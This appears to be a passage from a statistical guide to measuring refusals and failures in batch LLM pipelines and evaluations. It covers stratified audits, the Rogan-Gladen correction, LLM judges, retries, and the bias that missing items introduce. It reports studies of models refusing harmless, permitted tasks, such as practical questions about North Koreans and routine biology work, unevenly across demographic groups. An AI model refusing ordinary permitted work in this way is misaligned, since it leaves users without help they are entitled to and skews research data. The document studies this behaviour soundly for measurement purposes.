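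A failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many labels to estimate with the same relative precision. Reichherzer and colleagues propose a method that avoids much of this labeling by making the failure more common and then calculating back to the original rate. But it needs the full next-token probabilities from both the original model and the one that fails more often, which a team using a commercial API usually can't get.

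### Reading more of the suspicious items

The shop can find more refusals with the same amount of reading by dividing the titles that passed into groups, or *strata*. One group might contain 3,300 suspicious titles, such as very short ones, those with incomplete product records and those that a refusal classifier scored just below its threshold. The reviewer reads a random sample of 1,000 titles from this group and 2,000 from the rest.

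| Group | Titles | Read | Refusals found | Rate | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 3,300 | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% | 139 |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 45 |
| Total | 93,300 | 3,000 | 43 | 0.2% after weighting | 184 |

The reviewer now finds 43 refusals instead of 6. Dividing 43 by 3,000 would give a rate of 1.4%, seven times too high, because suspicious titles make up a third of the sample but only 3.5% of the titles that passed. The correct estimate multiplies each group's rate by its share of the titles and adds the results:

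0.042 × 3,300/93,300 + 0.0005 × 90,000/93,300 = 0.00197, or about 0.2%

Choi and colleagues point out that this works even if the score used to form the groups is inaccurate. A bad score makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result. Reading only the suspicious titles would bias it, because the shop would never see the refusals that look ordinary.

The estimate is also more precise, with a typical sampling error of about 48 refusals instead of 75. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary group, where each refusal in the sample represents 45 in the run. The error is smallest when the number of titles read in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's refusal rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The shop would then read roughly 740 suspicious titles and 2,260 ordinary ones. The rates are unknown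 at the start, so the shop would have to guess them or read a small pilot sample first.

Sampling the same number of answers from every group can give a much less accurate estimate than sampling in proportion to group size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. A few groups contained most of the answers. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal shares, 2.46 with proportional shares and 2.41 with the best possible allocation.

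### Sampling items that a later step cleared

A sample of the titles that passed the filter can still give a wrong estimate of recall if the pipeline has a second step. Lawyers have learned this from searching large collections for documents they must give to the other side. Software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones, and an *elusion test* estimates recall from a sample of the unread documents.

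ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample suggests the unread documents include 80,000 relevant ones, so recall seems to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the other two groups show that 10% of the documents marked relevant are not, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are. The correct figure is 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%.

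The error rates in this example are high, but real cases can be similar. ACEDS quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100%. An expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%, partly because reviewers had wrongly marked relevant documents as irrelevant.

The shop has the same problem when a judge checks the flagged titles. In the earlier example, the judge confirmed 1,808 of the 6,700 flagged titles, of which 1,710 were refusals, and cleared the other 4,892, of which 90 were refusals. If the shop treats every confirmed title as a refusal and samples only the 93,300 titles that the filter passed, it will estimate recall at 91%. True recall is 1,710 out of 2,000, or 85.5%. The shop therefore needs to sample separately from the titles that the filter passed, those that the judge cleared and those that the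 judge confirmed.

### When reviewers disagree

All these estimates treat the reviewer's labels as correct. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which barristers searched 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit for ten topics. For six topics, the researchers could compare the elusion test with a blind review of samples from every group. The elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five topics and understated it by 14 on the sixth. Two of the paper's authors had an interest in the outcome because they developed a rival search tool, which did better in the study.

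The study also shows that the recall estimate can depend heavily on who reads the sample. For one topic, the elusion test gave a recall of 91% when the original reviewers read the sample and 40% when an independent reviewer did. For another, the independent reviewer's labels raised the estimate from 67% to 93%. O'Halloran and colleagues note that the original reviewers often know that the sample isn't supposed to contain relevant documents, which may make them less likely to find any. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, argues that recall estimates are meaningful only if the labels are independent of the process under test.

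The shop can hide the filter's decisions from the reviewer by mixing the 3,000 titles with a few hundred flagged ones and some seeded refusals, in random order. The seeded refusals also show how often the reviewer overlooks a refusal. If the reviewer overlooks 3 of 30, the 6 refusals found in the sample probably represent nearly 7, and the estimate of missed refusals rises from 187 to about 207.

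Each refusal in the sample stands for 31 in the run, so wrongly labelling one good title as a refusal adds 31 to the estimate. A second person should check all six replies labelled as refusals. If two of them are borderline, such as a usable title followed by an apology, the shop can report both estimates, 124 missed refusals without them and 187 with them.

### Correcting for a detector's known errors

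If the shop already knows the filter's error rates, it can estimate the refusal rate from the flagged share alone. Suppose *q* is the share of titles flagged, *r* is the filter's recall and *f* is the share of good titles that it wrongly flags. The flagged titles are the refusals it catches plus the false alarms:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for the true rate *p* gives the *Rogan-Gladen formula*, which two researchers published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

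*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The filter flagged 6.7% of the titles. Assuming that *r* is 90% and *f* is 5%, the corrected rate is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%, which matches the true rate.

The shop has to estimate *r* and *f* from labelled examples, and when failures are rare, a small error in *f* can make the result badly wrong.

| Assumed share of good titles flagged | Corrected refusal rate |
|---|---|
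| 4% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.8% |
| 7% | −0.4% |

If the shop estimated *f* by running the filter on 500 good titles, the result could easily be off by almost two percentage points. The corrected rate could then be from zero to about 4%. Even with 3,000 good titles, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points. Reading 3,000 random titles from the whole run and counting the refusals would give a margin of 0.5 points.

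*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The standard error was this large mainly because the study used to measure false positives included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

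The formula fails when *r* equals *f*, because the denominator is zero. This could happen if the shop applied an English phrase list to German titles and the list flagged 5% of refusals and 5% of good titles. The flagged share would then be 5% whatever the true rate. A negative result, like the last one in the table, means the assumed error rates can't be right for this run.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed also performs poorly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjusted version that adds one correct and one incorrect result when estimating each of the two error rates. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

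Lee and colleagues also show that the correction still works when the true rate changes between runs, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same. The shop could then measure those error rates once and reuse them. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. The difference *r* − *f* summarises how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For one judge marking biology questions, it was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one such comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look clearly worse. The shop should measure the filter's error rates again whenever it changes the model, since a new model may word its refusals differently.

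### Can an LLM judge replace the human audit?

A judge could label all 93,300 titles that passed, instead of a sample. With the error rates assumed earlier, it would flag 190 of the 200 refusals and about 1,860 good titles. Counting every flagged title as a failure would give a residual rate of 2.2%, about ten times the true rate.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines these labels with a small human sample:

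estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate in the sample)

If the random sample happens to contain too many refusals, the judge will probably flag a larger share of the titles there than elsewhere, so the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ controls how much the judge's labels count. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

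Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge helps:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human labels, *N* is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The shop's judge labels 98% of the titles correctly, but its ρ² is only about 0.09 because false alarms outnumber the refusals almost ten to one. With a suitable weight λ, adding the judge's labels to the 3,000 human labels would make the estimate as precise as one from about 3,270 human labels alone. With λ set to 1, the estimate would be about three times less precise than one from the 3,000 human labels alone. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good titles, ρ² would be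 about 0.64, and a suitable weight would make the estimate as precise as one from about 7,800 human labels.

Experiments on other tasks also show limited reductions in human labeling. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to exam questions and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its errors would have taken about four times as many human labels as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. No pairing reduced the number of labels needed for questions with images.

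Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and none beat human labels alone. One judge did on a different test, so the result depends on the task. Recognising a refusal is easier than either of these tasks, but a corrected judge helps most when about half the items are failures, and here failures are rare. By the formula in that paper, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often is useful only if its error rate is below about 2% when 2% of items are failures, and below about 0.2% when 0.2% are.

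Better statistics can help a little. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. Also grouping items by the judge's confidence made the squared error up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. A 30% reduction is roughly what the shop would gain from reading 40% more titles.

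Arawjo advises choosing outputs for human labeling at random and never using those labels to tune the judge. The same applies to the filter. If the reviewer finds "Product Title Unavailable" in the sample and the shop adds it to the phrase list, the shop needs a new sample to measure the updated filter's recall.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, but that is far too few for rare failures. A random sample of 30 titles that passed would have only about a 6% chance of containing a refusal. If the reviewer and the judge both accept all 30, the method finds no errors and treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two artificial disagreements to the sample, one in each direction.

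The judge is more useful for choosing which titles people read. It would flag about 2,050 of the 93,300, and a reviewer could read a random 1,000 of these and a random 2,000 of the rest. The flagged sample should contain about 93 refusals, which suggests about 190 among all the flagged titles. The unflagged sample will probably contain none, in which case the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 140 refusals among all the unflagged titles. Because a person labels both samples, the judge's mistakes can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

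## Retrying, replacing or excluding failed items

For each kind of failure, the table gives a first step for handling the flagged item and a second in case the first doesn't work.

| Failure | First step | If the item still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit, overload, server error or expired batch item | Send the same request later | Record as missing |
| Truncated reply | Raise the token limit | Split the input |
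| Empty reply with a normal stop reason | Send the same request once more | Use another model |
| Classifier refusal | Use another model, or change the prompt if the category is "reasoning_extraction" | Send to a person |
| Model-written refusal, input incomplete | Complete the input | Record as missing |
| Model-written refusal, input complete | Change the prompt or use another model | Send to a person |
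| Off-task reply | Change the prompt | Use another model |
| Error string from the pipeline's own code | Fix the code and extract the text again from the stored response | Send the same request again |
| Reply from an unwanted model | Send the request to the intended model without a fallback | Record as missing |

Recording an item as missing means storing a null and the reason for the failure, never a default label. A team that changes the prompt only for failed items should also record which prompt produced each reply, since the new wording may change the style or the labels.

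### Which requests to send again

A rate-limit error has nothing to do with the item's content, so the same request will probably succeed a minute later, as it did for Koji.

A safety classifier refuses a request because of its content, which a retry with the same model doesn't change. According to Anthropic, the extra attempts also count against the rate limit. The pipeline needs separate rules for refusals and rate-limit errors because Anthropic's automatic fallback responds only to safety classifier refusals, while rate-limit errors are returned directly to the caller.

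Model-written refusals are less predictable. Most pipelines run the model at a *temperature* above zero, so the software chooses each token partly at random. *RAW* (2026), which measures whether refusals drive users away from a chatbot, relies on this randomness. Among messages that a moderation tool rated as slightly risky, it found groups of near-identical prompts that had received both refusals and answers. Retrying a borderline request once can therefore be worthwhile, but it is a bad idea when the refusal gave a good reason. For example, if the model first writes that the product record is blank and then produces a title on the retry, it has probably made the title up.

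The software around the model can also affect the refusal rate. In September 2026, the biology software company LatchBio tested Claude Fable 5.1 with two *harnesses*, programs that let a model run commands and read files. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time with the first harness and 16.8% with the second. The older Opus 5 usually refused more often with the second harness. A team that changes its harness should therefore measure the refusal rate again.

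### Retrying until a reply passes

Retrying an item until a reply passes the checks raises the risk of accepting a bad reply, because the checks may miss one on any attempt.

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's products have blank records, so no reply can be a real title. The narrow filter from the refusal example catches 90% of refusals. After one attempt, it has flagged 900 products and let 100 refusals through. If the program retries the flagged products and the filter's misses are independent, 271 refusals will have passed after three attempts and 651 after ten. With unlimited retries, all 1,000 products end up with an unflagged refusal as their title.

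Other products lie between these and the easy ones. If an attempt produces a good title with probability *g*, the check misses a share *m* of failures, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of good titles, then

share of failures among accepted titles = (1 − *g*)*m* / ((1 − *g*)*m* + *g*(1 − *f*))

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so retrying can't lower this share for any given product. The table uses the narrow filter's error rates (*m* = 10%, *f* = 5%).

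| Product | Chance of a good title per attempt | Failures among accepted titles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% |
| Difficult | 10% | 49% |
| Impossible | 0% | 100% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same problem with code. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks, kept those that passed the usual tests, and then ran stricter tests on them. Solutions from weaker models failed the stricter tests more often. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

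Stroebl and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for every faulty solution that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. When a faulty solution did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number of attempts for some models was zero. The models are old, but the same calculation applies to any model whose outputs are screened by an imperfect check.

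An LLM judge can make the problem worse because it sometimes accepts empty replies. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checks, reports that one judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% on maths problems. When replies consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening line, the average rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A program that retries until such a judge approves may eventually store a reply with no answer in it.

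The shop should allow two or three attempts before moving to the next step in the decision table, and it should store the attempt number. Titles that passed on a later attempt are more likely to be failures, so whoever samples the accepted titles should sample these as a separate group.

### Why failures are rarely random

Refusals depend on what the input is about, so losing 2% of the items to them can bias statistics that would barely change if the losses were spread evenly. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused nearly all tasks about pathogens and none about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

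Refusals can also depend on who the input is about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with requests for harmful text about a demographic group, such as an essay on why its members shouldn't hold important jobs. They turned 800 prompts from an existing safety dataset into templates with a gap for the group, then filled each gap with 41 groups in turn: 5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities. This produced 32,800 prompts, and those from the same template differed only in the group named. Another 9,600 prompts combined two groups, as in "Mexican men".

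They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last with two settings of its safety filter. They labelled each reply as compliance, a full refusal or a partial refusal, which does the task but adds a disclaimer or objection. The labelling had two steps:

1. They found each model's most frequent replies, confirmed by hand which were refusals, and searched for those phrases. This identified about 72% of all replies as full refusals.
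2. They asked the model that had written each remaining reply to label it, with examples and an instruction to explain its choice.

Two people from outside the team labelled 500 replies to check the method, which agreed with them on about 92%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98% for full refusals but only between 52% and 58% for the other two categories. The labellers' own agreement rate on partial refusals was only 49%. The findings about full refusals are therefore much more reliable than those about disclaimers.

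About 86% of the replies in this sample were full refusals, but the rate varied by group:

| Attribute | Refused most, across models | Refused least, across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

No sexual orientation was consistently near the top, but every model complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. Changing Gemini's safety setting had little effect on the overall rates. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate.

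Among prompts that a model refused for every group, refusals were also longer on average when the prompt was about men. A length check could therefore catch refusals about one group more often than those about another, which would further distort the measured rates.

Khorramrouz and Levy also took harmful text that Llama had written about one group and asked Llama to adapt it to a group it had refused to write about. Reviewers judged that Llama did so in about 90% of 500 cases. The wording of a task can therefore determine which items go missing, even when the subject is the same.

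Labeling or translating posts is quite different from generating new hate speech, so a pipeline that does either should have a refusal rate far below 86%. The study also ran each prompt only once, on models that are now old. But it shows that changing only the group in a prompt can change whether a model answers.

Harmless tasks can have the same problem. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, including how the model would feel about renting a room to one of them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the questions were about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Kashif and colleagues point out that the cause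 may be caution about sanctions on North Korea rather than prejudice, but either cause would leave the same gap in the data.

### How missing items change an estimate

Suppose a researcher uses a model to label 10,000 social media posts as hateful or not, and 1,000 of them are hateful. The model refuses 30% of the hateful posts and 1% of the others, and labels the rest correctly. It therefore refuses 390 posts, 300 of them hateful, and labels 700 of the remaining 9,610 as hateful.

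| Treatment of the 390 refusals | Calculation | Estimated share of hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 700 / 9,610 | 7.3% |
| Store them as "not hateful" | 700 / 10,000 | 7.0% |
| Store them as "hateful" | 1,090 / 10,000 | 10.9% |
| True share | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10.0% |

Excluding the 3.9% of posts that the model refused has lowered the estimate by more than a quarter. This is safe only if refusals are unrelated to the answer. If the model had refused 3.9% of both kinds of post, 961 of the remaining 9,610 would be hateful, which is still exactly 10%. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the few refusals in their study of edited posts. They attribute the refusals to offensive content, so these weren't random either.

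The second and third rows give the limits of the true share, 7.0% and 10.9%. Like the range for the shop's unread titles, these *worst-case bounds* require no assumption about the missing labels. They always differ by the share of missing items, here 3.9 percentage points. For a rating from 1 to 5, the researcher would calculate the average once with every missing item set to 1 and once with them all set to 5. The bounds don't account for wrong labels among the other 9,610 posts or for sampling error.

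The easiest way to narrow the bounds is to read some of the refused posts. About 77 of a random 100 from the 390 would be hateful, which gives an estimate of 10.0% for the whole dataset, with a margin of about 0.3 points. One person could also read all 390 in a few hours.

Excluding refusals can also create a false trend. If the provider relaxes its filter and the model refuses only 10% of hateful posts, the estimate rises from 7.3% to 9.2%. A researcher comparing two months might report an increase in hate speech even though the share of hateful posts had not changed.

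### Refusals in model evaluations

Model evaluations are batch runs too, and a refused question usually has no score of its own. Marking it wrong makes the model look less capable. Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and once with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the fallback mainly affected four benchmarks. On one of them, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, the combined score was 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures cut this to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average across many tests can hide the problem.

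Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to compare three treatments. Other models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and with 195 of 262 on SRE Bench. The last row of the table is calculated from these counts.

| Treatment | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Count the other models' answers | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Count those tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
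| Leave those tasks out | 86.5% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the highest figure is four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks that it handled alone, and how it would have done on the other 195 is unknown. Its solve rate on the full set could therefore be anywhere from 10.7%, if it would have failed all 195, to 85.1%, if it would have solved them all.

Smaller shares can matter when scores are close. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. Without credit for those answers, the score would be between 44% and 53%. Opus 4.8 itself scored less than 46%, so Fable 5 would probably still have ranked first.

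Refusals can cause the opposite error in a safety or fairness test, because they contain nothing objectionable. Kashif and colleagues ran seven bias-detection tools, including word lists and LLM judges, on the refusals they collected. Without refusals, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03. The model seemed to treat North Koreans more fairly because it refused more often when asked about them. One word list seemed to detect the unequal refusals only because its software matched the listed word "can" in "I can't".

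Some scoring methods give refusals credit as correct answers. *Eywa* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, found that a standard scorer could reward a refusal to answer an answerable question if the source text didn't contain the exact words of the expected answer. Its alternative score gives such refusals zero. LLM judges can also score refusals too high. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), refusals were supposed to score about 1, but 9.4% of 192 scored 2 or more, partly because judges rewarded related facts in the reply.

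### Exclude them, count them as failures, or report both

*JudgeSense*, which tests LLM judges with reworded prompts, argues for excluding refusals because they contain no answer to assess. A judge that refuses one version of a prompt hasn't contradicted itself, so scoring the refusal as a disagreement would be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the calls that compared passages about COVID-19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Counting Sonnet's refusals as badly formatted output would have raised its format failure rate from 22.4% to 41.7%.

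Excluding failed items means that each model is scored on a different set of items. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one of LatchBio's benchmarks, and LatchBio found the model hard to compare with Opus 5 because the answered tasks were few and differed in difficulty. Evaluators can instead compare models on the tasks that all of them answered. *JudgeSense* does this alongside its main results, using 187 of 250 items, and the results hardly changed. But such a comparison covers only the subjects on which the most cautious model will answer.

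Counting refusals as failures prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing items as wrong, so every model is scored on the same number of questions. This also matches users' experience, since a refusal doesn't give them the answer they need.

The drawback is that the score no longer measures ability alone. It can change when a provider adjusts a filter, and good behaviour can lower it. *JMed48k* removed the images from some questions, and GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. The test scored these replies as wrong, although they would be the right response to a blank scan in a shop's pipeline.

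Publishing both results is better for most evaluations, and it takes little extra work once the pipeline has recorded the refusals. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting a refusal rate for each group together with a bias score for the answers. *JudgeSense* also gives worst-case bounds, which put Sonnet's consistency on the COVID-19 passages between 48.6% and 74.6%. That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

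The headline figure should depend on the question. A company choosing a model for its customers needs the score that counts refusals as failures, or the score with the fallback it plans to use. A researcher studying what a model knows needs the score on answered questions, along with the share it refused. In a survey of hateful posts, "failure" isn't a possible value, so the researcher should record refusals as missing and give bounds on the result.

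### When a second model fills the gaps

Labelling refused items with another model usually improves an estimate. Suppose a second model labels all 390 refused posts, and it correctly labels 80% of the hateful ones but wrongly labels 5% of the others as hateful. This adds about 245 posts to the 700 the first model labelled hateful and raises the estimate to 9.4%, much closer to the true 10%.

But the second model doesn't label a random sample of the posts. If the first model refuses posts about religion A more often than posts about religion B, the second model will label a larger share of the posts about A. If the second model is also more likely to label a post hateful, hatred of A will seem more common than it is, and part of the measured difference between the religions will come from using two models.

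The researcher can measure this by having the second model label 500 random posts that the first model has labelled. Frequent disagreement is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the models may agree on ordinary posts and differ on the offensive ones that caused the refusals. A person should therefore also label a sample of the refused posts. If the comparison between groups is the main result, it may be better to have the second model label all 10,000 posts, provided it refuses few of them.

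Long tasks make the mixture harder to separate. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. A fallback model that takes over then inherits some of the first model's work, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, therefore scored such tasks separately. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took part.

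### The counts to publish

A reader should be able to trace every item from the plan to the final figure. The table shows invented counts for the 10,000 posts.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Planned | 10,000 |
| Labelled by the first model, first attempt | 9,520 |
| Labelled by the first model after a retry | 90 |
| Refused by the first model's safety filter | 240 |
| Refused by the first model in its own words | 150 |
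| Refused posts labelled by the second model | 340 |
| Refused posts labelled by a person | 40 |
| Refused posts left without a label | 10 |

The two rows for the first model's labels and the last three rows add up to 10,000. The researcher should give the same counts for each group the study compares, such as each language or religion. The report should also include the estimate from the first model alone, the estimate with the gaps filled, and the bounds for any items still missing. It should list the model names, run dates, prompts, retry limit and estimated residual failure rate among the accepted items.

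*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes close to this standard. It lists how many answers the researchers planned, received and could interpret for each model, and it stores refusals without scoring them. It also describes the refusals. For one Gemini model, 118 of 121 flagged replies were thoughtful answers that declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale, so a refusal count alone would have been misleading.

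Each count needs a clear unit. Artificial Analysis gave a fallback rate of about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. These figures don't show whether fallbacks became less common, because one long answer can contain as many tokens as a hundred short ones.

The exact rule for detecting refusals should also be public, because a small detail can change the result. Kashif and colleagues searched for "I can't", but their first search recognised only straight apostrophes and missed 20 of Llama's refusals, all about North Koreans. Without those, Llama seemed to refuse practical questions about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as questions about Americans, when the true ratio was 1.76.
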